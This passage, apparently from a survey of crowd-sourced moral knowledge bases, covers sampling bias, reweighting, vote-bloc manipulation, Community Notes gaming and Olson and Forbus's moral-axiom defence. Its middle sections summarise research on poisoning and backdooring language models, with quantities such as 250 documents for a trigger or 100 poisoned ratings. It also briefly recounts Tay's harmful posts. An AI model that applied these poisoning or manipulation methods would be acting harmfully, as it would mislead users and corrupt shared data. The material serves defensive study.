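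A single output can hide disagreement over a question such as abortion. An early version of Delphi returned "It's murder" for "Aborting a baby", and a later version returned "It's acceptable". Fraser and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which 59% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% said it should be illegal. The poll was about law rather than morality, but neither output reflects how divided Americans are on abortion.

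Recruiting more contributors of the same kind makes the figures more precise but not more representative. The Moral Machine gathered 39.6 million decisions about driverless cars from over 2.3 million people, but Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *The Moral Machine experiment* that these people selected themselves. Among those who completed an optional survey, about 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

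The researchers argue that their sample resembles the people most likely to adopt driverless cars early. That would make it suitable for an entry about early customers, but the cars will also share the road with pedestrians who don't want one. A stronger defence of the sample is that none of the six personal characteristics the project examined, including gender, age and religiosity, reversed the direction of a preference. Men and women both preferred to spare women, for example, though women did so more strongly. This suggests that a different mix of visitors would have changed the size of many effects more than their direction.

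### Correcting the mix by reweighting

Reweighting gives more influence to people from groups with too few contributors and less to people from groups with too many. Each person's weight is

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the contributors

Unlike a reliability weight, a weight that corrects for who contributed doesn't depend on how accurate or sincere the person is. Suppose group A makes up 80% of contributors but half of the population, and group B makes up the rest of both. In group A, 90% say an act is wrong, compared with 30% in group B.

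| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Answers of "wrong" | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Weight of each answer | 0.625 | 2.5 | |
| Weighted answers of "wrong" | 45 | 15 | 60 |

The correction lowers the proportion calling the act wrong from 78% to 60%. That is still a majority, but the correction could change the entry. An early version of Rzepka and Araki's program accepted a judgement only when more than two-thirds of people shared it, and only the raw figure would pass that test.

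The correction makes the estimate less precise because it relies heavily on group B's 20 answers. A common approximation for how many equally weighted answers the data are worth is

effective number = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights = 100² ÷ 156.25 = 64

If three more people in group B had said "wrong", the raw figure would have risen by 3 points and the corrected one by 7.5. With only one contributor from group B and 99 from group A, the corrected figure would be about as precise as one based on four equally weighted answers. Recruiting more people from group B is better than relying on such large weights. Large weights also magnify the effect of mistakes about membership. In the original example, someone who falsely claims to belong to group B has four times the influence of an honest member of group A.

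Awad and colleagues reweighted their American Moral Machine data to match census data on age, gender, income and education. They divided people into 300 combinations of these characteristics and discarded the 20 that had no Moral Machine respondents, which covered less than 4% of the census sample. Reweighting changed the results little, except for the preference for sparing pedestrians. The uneven mix of these four characteristics therefore had little effect on most of the original American figures, but the figures could still be biased in other ways.

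Reweighting also requires deciding which population matters. Awad and colleagues considered three options for worldwide results. Leaving countries in proportion to their visitors favours those where the site was popular, weighting them equally makes Luxembourg count as much as China, and weighting them by population gives the largest countries most of the influence. They regard all three as defensible and open to criticism. A builder should publish the weights and the unweighted figures so that users can choose differently.

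### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting cannot correct for a group that contributed no answers. All of NormBank's annotators lived in the United States, so reweighting their answers could not produce a survey of Cambodia. The project would have to recruit people there. The Moral Machine's makers similarly say in Behavioral Scientist that local governments would need to run their own surveys with representative samples.

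Weighting also assumes that participants resemble the members of their group who didn't take part. Giving women half the total weight in the Moral Machine data corrects the balance between men and women, but the women who visited a website about driverless cars may think differently from women who never would. Builders also can't correct for a characteristic that nobody recorded. If religion affects an answer and the builders recorded only age and gender, religious people can remain underrepresented within every age group.

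Even a representative crowd can judge only the cases it is given. The paired actions in Scruples came from Reddit anecdotes, and Lourie and colleagues found that they mostly concern family, friends and romantic partners. Reweighting the voters wouldn't add moral problems that people on the forum seldom write about, such as how a village should share its water.

The choice of forum can also affect the verdicts. In a sample of the Scruples anecdotes, 54% of the votes blamed only the other person and 30% blamed only the author. People may be more willing to post quarrels in which they expect support, and voters read only the author's side. A model trained on these anecdotes could learn that whoever tells the story is usually in the right. Correcting for who voted would still leave the accounts one-sided.

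The Social Chemistry rules provide some evidence that the source matters. Galarnyk and colleagues used 100 rules from each of four sources and measured how far 11 models' answers were from the most common human answer. When the prompt included a table explaining the options, nine of the models were furthest from the human answers on rules from the *Dear Abby* advice column. On a five-option scale, GPT-4o was off by an average of 0.76 steps on rules from short stories and 1.07 on those from *Dear Abby*, so testing it on only one source would have given a misleading estimate for the others.

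A census can show what share of a population is over 60, but there is no equivalent count of the moral situations people face. Talat and colleagues say it's unclear what would make a sample of situations representative. Builders can still take cases from several sources, report results for each source, and ask people from underrepresented groups to supply cases from their own lives as well as judge other people's.

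## Organised manipulation and how to limit it

A crowd can match the census demographically and still include people working together to change what a knowledge base records. An advocacy group might want a model to call abortion murder, or to call it acceptable. A company might want lenient verdicts on how it treats animals, and a government might want criticism of its leaders marked as disrespectful. Some people would manipulate the data for fun. One slanted entry can affect a model's answers to many users, so even a small success may be worth the effort.

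People who write norms have the most freedom to manipulate the data, because they choose the subject and the wording as well as the verdict. Most rules in Social Chemistry have only one annotator, so no vote corrects a slanted rule. People who vote on existing items can only choose between answers, but their votes determine the final entry. Users of a finished chatbot can rate its replies, and some developers train the next version on those ratings. Anyone can post comments on public web pages that a company may later collect as training text, but they can't control which pages the company keeps.

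### How many accounts it takes

Suppose a builder sends each yes-or-no item to five raters picked at random from a large pool, and stores the majority answer. A bloc of organised accounts makes up a share *b* of the pool and always gives the same answer. If honest raters give that answer with probability *h*, the chance that any one rater gives it is

p = b + (1 − b)h

The bloc's answer wins if at least three of the five raters give it:

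P(win) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Bloc's share of the pool | Honest raters all disagree with the bloc | 40% of honest raters agree with the bloc |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 32% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 43% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 54% |
| 30% | 16% | 65% |

A 10% bloc rarely captures an item on which honest people agree, though it would still capture about 860 of 100,000 such items. It gains much more on divided items, where the result arouses little suspicion because the minority's answer often wins even without manipulation.

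Adding raters helps only with unanimous items. With eleven raters instead of five, a 10% bloc captures a unanimous item about 0.03% of the time. On the divided item, the bloc raises the minority answer's chance of winning from 25% to 39%, a bigger gain than with five raters. Once the bloc exceeds a sixth of the pool, the minority answer becomes the majority answer on that item, so each extra rater makes capture more likely. Storing the share of raters who gave each answer limits the damage, because a 10% bloc then changes the minority answer's recorded share from 40% to 46% instead of reversing the verdict.

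All of this assumes that the builder chooses who rates what. If accounts can choose their own items, three colluding accounts can decide the result of any item that takes five ratings, however large the pool of raters is. They could also reverse a typical forum verdict in which eight honest voters have split five to three.

### Flooding a system that weighs testimony

Giving doubtful accounts a low reliability weight doesn't stop them if there are enough of them. Suppose one speaker with a reliability of 0.9 says that a group considers an act optional, and ten accounts with a reliability of only 0.3 each say that the group forbids it. Dempster's rule, which Olson and Forbus use to combine testimony, treats the ten as independent witnesses. The chance that all ten are unreliable is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, so together they count as one speaker with a reliability *s* of 0.97175. The support for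 "forbidden" is then

0.1s ÷ (1 − 0.9s) ≈ 0.77

Support for "optional" falls to about 0.20. Seven accounts would have been enough to outweigh the reliable speaker. With ten, the learner no longer accepts that the act is optional, though it would have accepted this from the reliable speaker alone. With thirteen, support for "forbidden" passes the acceptance threshold of 0.9, and the learner records a norm that may not exist.

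*Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* acknowledges the risk of flooding, but its remedy, counting only each speaker's latest statement, would not stop thirteen accounts that each speak once. A builder who suspects that accounts are linked can treat them as one witness. Ten linked accounts would then have a combined reliability of 0.3, and support for "forbidden" would fall to 0.04.

### Effects on trained models

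In *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority*, Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022) tested whether a language model has absorbed enough ordinary morality from its earlier training to resist bad entries. They took norms from the Moral Stories dataset and reversed each one, so that "Not tipping your server is rude" became "You should not tip your server", and swapped the labels on the matching actions. They then further trained seven language models on either the original or the reversed set. Given a norm and an action, each model had to classify the action as moral or immoral under that norm.

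The models learned the reversed norms about as well as the originals. The best one got 94.2% of the original cases right when trained on the original norms, and 93.0% of the reversed cases right when trained on the reversed norms. Models trained only on reversed norms got 23% to 35% of the original cases right, while guessing would have given 50%. Each question stated the original norm, so the models had apparently learned which acts to condemn instead of how to apply a norm.

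When Kiehne and colleagues trained the best model on original, reversed and neutral norms together, it got 90.8% of the original cases and 88.1% of the reversed ones right. A model can therefore distinguish conflicting norms if each verdict comes with the norm behind it, which is a good reason to store verdicts and norms together. But the researchers reversed every norm in the set, which no outsider could do to a real collection unnoticed. Their results show that earlier training gives little protection, but they don't show how few bad entries would do harm.

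Studies of preference data, in which raters choose the better of two answers, suggest that a small amount of poisoned data can be enough to manipulate a model. *SAFER* (2025) cites one experiment in which 0.5% poisoned data planted a hidden behaviour, and another in which flipping 0.3% of the labels, or 300 in a set of 100,000 comparisons, was enough to manipulate the model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a log-linear relation, measured with the PoisonBench benchmark, between the amount of poisoned data and its effect. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the amount, the first few poisoned examples do the most harm.

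Flipped labels are also hard to recognise. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that preference data is noisy even without an attacker, because comparisons can be difficult, experts are scarce and annotators differ systematically.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker who, like an ordinary chatbot user, can only write prompts and vote replies up or down. They trained a model on 2,000 ratings, of which 200 favoured false claims about an invented animal called a wag. The model then chose the false claim in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without them. The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the data, so a company can't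 rely on its honest users to dilute them. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so routine testing would not have revealed the problem.

The attack worked much less well when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with half of the 10,000 ratings poisoned, the model gave poisoned answers only 16% of the time. Insecure computer code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers after 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest it's easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to plant a new belief. A contested moral question is probably closer to the code than to the wag, because the model has already seen arguments for both answers. However, the researchers used small models, and commercial developers may filter the feedback they receive.

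Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of four sizes trained on text collected from the web. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. But the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and changing a model's moral outlook may need far more documents. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger's effect.

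Planted text also has to survive a company's data cleaning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text posted in public comment sections. They detected comments on 3.4% of web pages. When they simulated planting text there, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters:

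0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

This is 0.13% of pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training collection. Graf and colleagues also trained models on small amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse, and the models' preferences shifted as intended. After further training to follow instructions, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, but the larger ones kept less than 15%. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found that false beliefs planted during later training persisted when the questions took a different form, and carried over more weakly to other languages.

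### Demonstrations and real campaigns

In all of these experiments, the researchers poisoned their own data or simulated doing so. None of the studies documents an organised campaign against a moral knowledge base. The evidence of real manipulation comes from other crowd-sourced projects. In the mid-2010s, the English-language Wikipedia received an estimated 9,000 or so malicious edits a day, though that figure doesn't separate organised groups from lone pranksters.

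Another example is Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write short corrections to misleading posts and other users rate them. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports of politically motivated down-rating. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research in which contributors disproportionately flagged and rated content they disagreed with. Many people doing this independently can have the same effect as an organised bloc.

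The lack of documented campaigns against moral knowledge bases is only slightly reassuring, because a successful campaign would leave entries that look like ordinary opinions, and few builders have kept the records needed to find them.

### Requiring support from opposed groups

Community Notes deals with voting blocs by asking who supports a note as well as how many people do. Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the algorithm models each rating as

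predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings and *iᵤ* is how generous the rater tends to be. The two *f* terms place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political orientation. The note's own score, *iₙ*, is what remains after accounting for these terms. The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, and X publishes a note only if its score is above a threshold, typically 0.40.

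Suppose a moral knowledge base using this method has 100 raters, 90 at −1 on the scale and 10 at +1. If all 90 endorse an entry and all 10 reject it, viewpoint explains the whole difference. The predicted rating midway between the camps is 0.5. Subtracting a baseline of 0.17, the value estimated from X's data, leaves a score of 0.33, so the entry fails despite having 90% support. An entry endorsed by 75% of each camp scores 0.58 and passes. A bloc that votes together for one side's views therefore gains little from being large. This example assumes raters of neutral generosity and omits the real algorithm's penalty on large values.

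A rater's position on the scale depends only on past ratings, so organised accounts can build up histories that make them look like opponents, then agree on the note they want published. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Gaming Consensus* with real Community Notes data. Fewer than ten ratings per note, costing about $30, could push as many as 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold. No note that already scored low enough to count as "not helpful" could be pushed over it so cheaply.

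Several of these researchers work on Community Notes for X's parent company, and they tested only the core algorithm, without X's other safeguards. They found that a "not helpful" rating occasionally raises a note's score. If a note's supporters are all on one side, a "not helpful" rating from someone further out on that side makes support seem to increase towards the centre. *Needs More Ratings* observes that nobody has formally established what this kind of ranking guarantees. It proposes an additional publishing rule with guarantees stated as axioms. These draw on principles such as monotonicity, which requires that extra support never hurts an item.

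Blocking a note is simpler than getting one published. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a coordinated 20% of raters could suppress every helpful note from one side while leaving the other side's notes untouched. When honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate their own side's notes, as few as 5% could suppress most of them. The algorithm removes raters who often disagree with its decisions, but this filter failed once about 12% of raters were marking down helpful notes from either side. By then they had shifted the consensus the filter used to identify them. Filters that score contributors to a moral knowledge base by agreement could fail in the same way.

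Even without manipulation, the method is very selective. X published only 8.3% of the notes submitted up to January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. In the simulations with only honest raters, the method typically left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished. A moral knowledge base that accepted only entries with cross-group support would contain hardly anything on abortion or eating meat. Builders can instead label those entries as widely agreed and store the rest with their spread of answers.

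### What other defences cost

Selvam and colleagues also estimated which defences would make manipulation more expensive. Almost all of their estimated $30 a note is the cost of the accounts. X requires each account to have a phone number from a trusted carrier, which costs about $3 a month, so ten accounts cost about $30, while ten votes cost about 50 cents.

If raters are assigned at random and only 1% of accounts get to rate a given note, a manipulator needs about 100 times as many accounts for each vote, which raises the cost to roughly $3,000. X lets people rate any note they like, but it also recalculates each note's score using only the ratings it asked contributors for, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much.

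Builders of a moral knowledge base can go further by letting people judge only the items assigned to them at random. If each item goes to five raters from a pool of 1,000, the chance that three particular accounts all receive a given item is about one in 17 million. However, five random raters may know nothing about the subject. For an entry on Cambodian New Year, the builders would need to draw at random from people who know the holiday, and a manipulator could claim to be one of them.

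Detecting accounts that act together works best against a bloc that uses the same accounts repeatedly. X looks for unusual patterns in who rates the same notes, and can drop the suspicious ratings or recalculate the scores without them. New accounts have no rating history in which to find such patterns. On moral questions, agreement alone is poor evidence of coordination, because members of a congregation or an animal welfare group may sincerely answer every question alike. Twenty accounts created in the same week that all choose the same obscure item within an hour are more suspicious. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in accepted notes from one side, which fell from about 20% to 1% under attack in their simulations.

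Several simpler measures are worth combining, because each has an obvious gap.

| Defence | How it limits a bloc | Cost to honest contributors | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Make each account more expensive | Exclude people without the right documents or phone; weaken anonymity | Real people who coordinate will pass |
| Caps per person | Limit how many entries an account can affect | Turn away careful people who would do more | A bloc can add accounts |
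| Records of origin | Let the builder withdraw everything from one source | Could expose people with unpopular views | Can't undo training that has already happened |
| Delayed publication | Gives other raters time to respond | New entries arrive late | A patient bloc can wait |

Caps are useful only alongside identity checks. If each account can judge at most 50 items, three accounts that choose their own items can capture no more than 50 entries, and capturing 1,000 would take 60 accounts. For user feedback, a cap should limit the number of ratings per person on each topic, since a hundred poisoned ratings can matter even among thousands of honest ones. Identity checks can make people less willing to admit an unpopular view. A separate organisation could therefore verify contributors and give the builder only an anonymous number for each.

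Records of origin should stay with an entry through every later step. Removing one bad Social Chemistry rule from Delphi's training data, for instance, would mean finding the roughly five examples made from it. If a model has already trained on them, the builder may have to retrain it. Comments copied from public web pages often have no trustworthy record of who wrote them, which is a reason to leave them out of a moral knowledge base.

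Delay harms a moral knowledge base much less than a fact-checking service, because a correction to a viral post does little good after a week, while a norm about tipping can wait a month. X waits 48 hours before releasing its rating data, so outsiders can't calculate scores as votes arrive. The wait gives only partial protection, since Selvam and colleagues could predict a note's position reasonably well from its text.

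Stopping a bloc that is very large, or that pushes an already popular view, requires checking the content of entries, which none of these measures does. Olson and Forbus, for example, have used moral axioms against adversarial training.

### Secret profiling on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has had to look for bad contributions on a huge scale. In the mid-2010s, automatic filters checked each edit to the English-language version before it appeared. Bots then reversed obvious vandalism within seconds, and human patrollers reviewed other edits from lists ranked by how suspicious they looked. Without this system, vandals would probably have ruined the encyclopedia, but the system also burdened honest editors, whose edits were sometimes wrongly reversed. The most active bot, ClueBot NG, had a limit of one wrongly reversed edit per 1,000 legitimate ones, compared with about one in 400 for human patrollers.

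The rankings were based on who was editing as well as what they wrote. Several tools applied extra scrutiny to people without a registered account. One also used the time of day, the day of the week and the editor's country, because vandalism was more common during the day, on weekdays and among American users. As a result, a careful American who edited without an account on a Tuesday afternoon came under suspicion for reasons unrelated to the edit.

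Most editors did not know this was happening. Wikipedia kept some filters private so that vandals couldn't get around them, and information about the other tools was scattered across many pages. About a third of newcomers received their first message from a bot, and many people whose edits a bot had reversed tried to argue with it. Human patrollers made mistakes too. One restored several paragraphs that an editor had deleted without explanation, and had to apologise after discovering that editors had agreed to the deletion on the article's discussion page.

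Reputation scores create a similar problem. If the scores are public, people can inflate them, for example by splitting one contribution into many small ones. Keeping the scores secret makes this harder, but then nobody can challenge a mistake. Starting newcomers at the lowest score treats them like known vandals, while starting them in the middle lets a vandal escape a bad record by opening a new account.

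Such profiling would do more harm in a moral knowledge base than in Wikipedia, where another editor can look up a deleted date and restore it. Nobody else can supply a contributor's sincere moral judgement. Extra suspicion of one country or of anonymous contributors would also change whose morals the collection describes. Builders should use profiles only to choose which contributions a person reviews, and require other evidence before removing anything. They can tell contributors in advance what kinds of information the checks use, while keeping the exact thresholds private, and offer a way to appeal. They should also publish removal rates for each group of contributors, so outsiders can see whether the checks mainly affect one group.

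## Checking contributions against fixed moral principles

Builders can also check an entry's content, regardless of who wrote it. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) gives a norm-learning system a few moral axioms, principles that the designers fix in advance and contributions cannot overturn. If a thousand accounts claim that it's good to kick dogs, the system still concludes that kicking dogs is wrong. But if they claim that people should slurp soup straight from the bowl, the system learns the custom, because no axiom forbids slurping.

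*Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) starts with the failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users who talked to it. Tay soon posted misogynistic and transphobic messages, and Microsoft took it down the day it was released. Olson argues that every system that learns its norms only from other people has the same weakness. Even if its current norms are good, it is right only by luck, because different teachers would have taught it the opposite. Olson's later dissertation compares such a system to Gullible Joe, who believes whatever his friends tell him. If they joke that the moon is made of cheese and it turns out to be, Joe has a true belief but no knowledge.

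### Morality and convention

A builder who wants to refuse some entries and leave others open needs a way to tell moral rules from customs. Olson and Forbus take theirs from developmental psychology. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg thought young children see all rules alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Elliot Turiel began testing this in the 1970s. He and his colleagues told children about someone who hits another child, or who wears pyjamas to school. They then asked the children whether the act was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, and whether it would be wrong elsewhere.

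By their fourth birthday, most children treated the two kinds of act differently. They usually said that hitting was wrong whatever the teacher said, because it hurts someone, but that wearing pyjamas was wrong only where a rule forbade it. Turiel concluded that moral rules concern harm, justice and rights, while conventions help people coordinate and an authority can change them.

This conclusion may not hold everywhere. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that people in India treated it as a moral offence for an eldest son to eat chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel and his colleagues replied that these people were also condemning a harm, because they believed the meal would keep the father's soul from salvation. In more recent studies, Berniūnas and colleagues asked participants directly whether acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag hurt anyone. Participants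 called many of these acts harmless but still judged them the way the children in Turiel's studies judged hitting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unsettled whether the conclusion holds across cultures. In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris doubts that the distinction matters much to philosophers, since recent research has led many to conclude that moral judgement isn't a distinct kind.

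People can hold a custom as firmly as a moral rule. In an experiment by Shaun Nichols, participants thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his water before drinking it, even if the hosts had said that anyone could. Under axioms about harm and fairness, that rule could be changed. Firmness also doesn't prove that a judgement is correct because, as the encyclopedia points out, showing that a judgement is moral doesn't show that it is true.

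Olson and Forbus write that some societies' moral beliefs are wrong, and they don't try to match every culture's sense of what is moral. They would accept the rule about chicken only as a custom.

### From "harming an agent" to "kicking a dog"

Like NormBank, the system stores each norm as a behaviour, a context and an evaluation. For a ban on smoking indoors, the behaviour is smoking, the context is being in a house, and the evaluation is "impermissible". An evaluation can also be "obligatory" or "optional".

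Keeping the context separate from the obligation prevents a known logical mistake. Suppose Jones must help Smith, who has been robbed. If the obligation includes the robbery, a program can infer that Smith ought to have been robbed. Olson and Forbus put the robbery in the context, so the program treats it as a fact about the situation.

An axiom has the same three parts, but its context is usually empty, which means that it applies everywhere. The experiment used five axioms. Four of them prohibit harming an agent, treating people unfairly, hindering their freedom and blocking their access to resources, and the other makes it obligatory to help an agent. (The dissertation's account of the experiment lists seven, adding bans on lying and on breaking agreements, and reports the same results.)

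To apply such general principles, the system needs background facts about the world, which come from a large knowledge base called NextKB. It also needs a rule of inheritance:

if A is a case of B, and B is impermissible, then A is impermissible

When someone asks about kicking a dog, the system sets up an imaginary scene in which an agent kicks a dog and the dog is harmed. It then tries to prove that the scene contains everything the axiom describes. The background facts include that a dog is a kind of agent and that kicking an agent is a way of harming one, so the scene is a case of harming an agent. The axiom has no context to satisfy, so kicking a dog is impermissible.

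The system keeps this conclusion separate from people's testimony. It uses belief functions to combine the testimony and work out what the population believes, then derives whatever follows from the axioms. If a conclusion follows from the axioms, the system adopts it, and otherwise it adopts the population's belief. This suits a moral knowledge base because nothing has to be deleted. The entry can record that most villagers approve of shunning a minority, as a descriptive standard requires, while a robot that uses the entry follows the axiom against unfairness.

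The axioms can block bad moral verdicts, but they don't check the facts behind those verdicts. *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners* (Rzepka and Araki, 2015) gives the hypothetical example of a malicious person who persuades a robot that the baby in a cradle is an old doll that needs throwing away. A ban on harming people wouldn't protect the baby, because the robot would classify it as an object. The paper also mentions the opposite error, in which a robot refuses to clean because it treats killing bacteria as immoral. If a crowd also supplies the background facts, builders need to check those at least as carefully as the moral entries.

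### The Inverted World experiment

Olson and Forbus tested the axioms on short descriptions of misbehaviour from earlier psychological studies, such as one person hitting another or a boy entering the girls' bathroom. They collected 133 descriptions, 109 of them distinct. Of the distinct descriptions, 34 were moral and 75 conventional.

They then reversed the evaluation of every norm to create the Inverted World, where people say that you should hit others, talk back to your teacher and eat with your fingers. They trained the system on these reversed norms, once with the axioms and once without, and asked it whether each act was permissible and why. They counted the original evaluation as correct for moral norms and the inverted one as correct for conventional norms, because a newcomer to the Inverted World should learn its conventions.

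| Test items | Right without axioms | Right with axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral, resting on a prohibition (27) | 0 | 27 |
| Moral, resting on an obligation (7) | 0 | 1 |
| All moral items (34) | 0 | 28 |
| Conventional (75) | 75 | 74 |

The reasons were mostly right as well. In 26 of the 28 correct moral answers, the system relied on the axiom the researchers had expected. In one of the other two, it classed coercing someone with a gun as harm instead of a loss of freedom. The one custom it did not learn was talking back to a teacher, because it found a link in the knowledge base between talking back and harm.

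With the unreversed norms, both versions answered every permissibility question correctly. The axioms therefore did not reduce accuracy when contributors were honest, at least on these questions.

### Why obligations fail

Six of the seven items that rested on an obligation failed, and the cause lies in the logic. An obligation passes in the opposite direction from a prohibition:

if A is a case of B, and A is obligatory, then B is obligatory

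If nobody may harm an agent, then nobody may kick, stab or poison one, since each of those is harm. But if everyone must help, it doesn't follow that you must help this injured stranger, because you could meet the obligation by helping somebody else. The rule implies only vaguer obligations, such as doing something social. When people in the Inverted World say that you should not help someone who is injured, the system can't derive a contradiction from its axiom, so it accepts the claim.

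Olson and Forbus connect this with Immanuel Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty, such as not lying, specifies exactly what to do or avoid. An imperfect duty, such as helping others, leaves people to judge when to help and how much.

The dissertation suggests two repairs. Designers could write narrower obligations, such as a duty to help someone who is unconscious, but they would need another axiom for each kind of need they could think of. Alternatively, the system could reason about what happens if nobody acts. Leaving an unconscious person in the street leads to harm, so the ban on harm might cover it. This looks more promising, but almost any failure to help leaves somebody worse off, so the designers would have to decide which failures count as harming. Until one of these repairs works, it will be easier for a manipulator to make a model callous than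 to make it violent.

### How far to trust the result

The zero in the first column of results was inevitable, because a system that adopts whatever people tell it will get every moral item wrong if everyone tells it the opposite of the truth. The comparison confirms that the axioms made the difference, but it doesn't measure them against any other defence, such as removing suspicious accounts.

Twenty-seven successes out of 27 is also a small sample. A system that missed one prohibition in ten would still get all 27 right about 6% of the time.

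A bigger concern is how much the designers helped the system. They inserted concepts by hand when NextKB lacked one that an axiom needed. According to Olson's dissertation, they also added 120 facts and 20 rules, or about four additions for every moral test item. One rule classifies banishing someone because they are disabled as discriminatory. Anyone building a moral reasoner has to supply such knowledge, and Olson considers the lack of it a serious obstacle. But the experiment can't show how the system would handle an act that nobody had prepared it for. In a fairer test, the designers would freeze the background facts before outsiders wrote the cases.

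The researchers also changed some labels, choosing the ones that fitted their axioms where the original studies disagreed about whether an act was moral or conventional. This makes the test set consistent but removes the cases in which the axioms might have conflicted with a psychologist's classification. The 98.7% score on conventions therefore partly measures how well the axioms agree with labels chosen to fit them.

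One test planned in Olson's 2022 design is missing. It involved trying to get exceptions to the axioms accepted, such as the claim that you can harm others in a coffee shop. The inheritance rule should block such claims, because an axiom with an empty context also holds in coffee shops. This would still be worth testing, since someone who wants to corrupt a knowledge base is more likely to propose a plausible exception than to claim that hitting people is a duty.

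### Whose principles they are

Axioms again let a few designers put their own values into the machine, which crowdsourcing was meant to prevent. Rzepka and Araki (2005), in *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, asked whether it wouldn't be safer for machines to imitate millions of people than to obey general rules decided by a few. They argued that most people behave ethically without studying ethics. They also expected their robot to have trouble with the verb "harm" in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

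Olson argues that we need axioms because moral claims have to rest on something. We could check what the moon is made of by joining the scientists and looking, but we can't observe that hitting people is wrong. If someone disputes that claim, we have to appeal to a more basic norm, such as the ban on harm, and then to still more basic ones until we reach a principle that both sides already accept. Olson assumes that some such principles are objectively true, and doubts that ethics has much to offer anyone who denies this.

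The dissertation also responds to the objection that axioms merely put the designers above everyone else. It argues that the axioms should be few and very abstract, so that they depend less on any one society. The designers should choose them as if behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in the society the axioms will govern. Olson claims to have "parried" the objection but is not sure of having disarmed it.

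Abstract principles attract wide agreement partly because they leave the disputed questions open, and somebody has to settle those in the background facts. The system counts a dog as an agent. If it also counts a hen as one, the same steps that forbid kicking a dog forbid slaughtering a hen, which would overrule most contributors' views on eating meat. If it doesn't, the axiom permits almost anything that people do to hens. Similarly, in the dispute over eating chicken after a father's death, a system whose background facts included the danger to the father's soul would derive a moral prohibition from the ordinary axiom against harm. Builders should therefore publish both the axioms and the facts that connect them to particular acts.

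The public could also choose the axioms, as it chose the principles in the Collective Constitutional AI experiment. The crowd would then set limits on its own later contributions. An organized group could try to swing that vote, but one vote on a handful of principles is easier to protect than a million separate entries.

### Surgery and other exceptions

A surgeon has a duty to cure a patient, which may require cutting them. Since the system treats whatever an obligation involves as obligatory too, it infers that causing harm is obligatory, which contradicts its axiom against harm. Olson and Forbus consider such contradictions useful because they identify moral dilemmas. A program or a person might resolve a dilemma by comparing the degrees of harm. In the long run, people can sometimes remove the dilemma, as they did by inventing anaesthesia.

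This answer works better for real dilemmas than for surgery. Few people see a moral conflict in an operation that the patient wants, and a system that flags one would also flag every vaccination and tooth extraction. In the dissertation's more modest position, the axioms might supply reasons for and against an act, and a human makes the final judgement. A knowledge base's entry on surgery would then include a note that surgery involves bodily harm, and a reviewer could add that the patient consents.

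Newer work from the same group offers a way to store exceptions, although it doesn't use moral axioms. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) covers one person's changing wishes. For example, Karli says, "Do not share my medical records", and later adds that her husband may know her prescriptions. The later permission is narrower than the ban, so it creates an exception and the rest of the ban stands. If she had first allowed her children to know about her health and then banned all sharing of her records, the later, broader ban would cancel the permission. A narrow ban limits a broad permission regardless of which came first. For sensitive matters such as privacy, the system treats anything she hasn't permitted as forbidden.

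Olson and colleagues proved that these rules never make the same act both permissible and impermissible in the same context. They also tested the rules in a chatbot, SocialBot, which answered correctly in all 1,536 artificial dialogues. The dialogues concerned only whether to reveal what someone likes, for example that Plato likes juice, so the result mainly confirms that the software follows the rules. The method can't yet weigh the wishes of several people.

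Such rules would suit customs and personal permissions, which people can change. They would be dangerous if applied to an axiom, because anyone could escape the ban on harm by adding a narrow permission later. Karli's exceptions are legitimate because the medical records are hers. A patient can likewise permit an operation on their own body, which a stranger can't do for them. Nobody on the internet can give permission for the dog. A builder who allows exceptions to an axiom should therefore record who may grant each one.

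### Checking entries against outside sources

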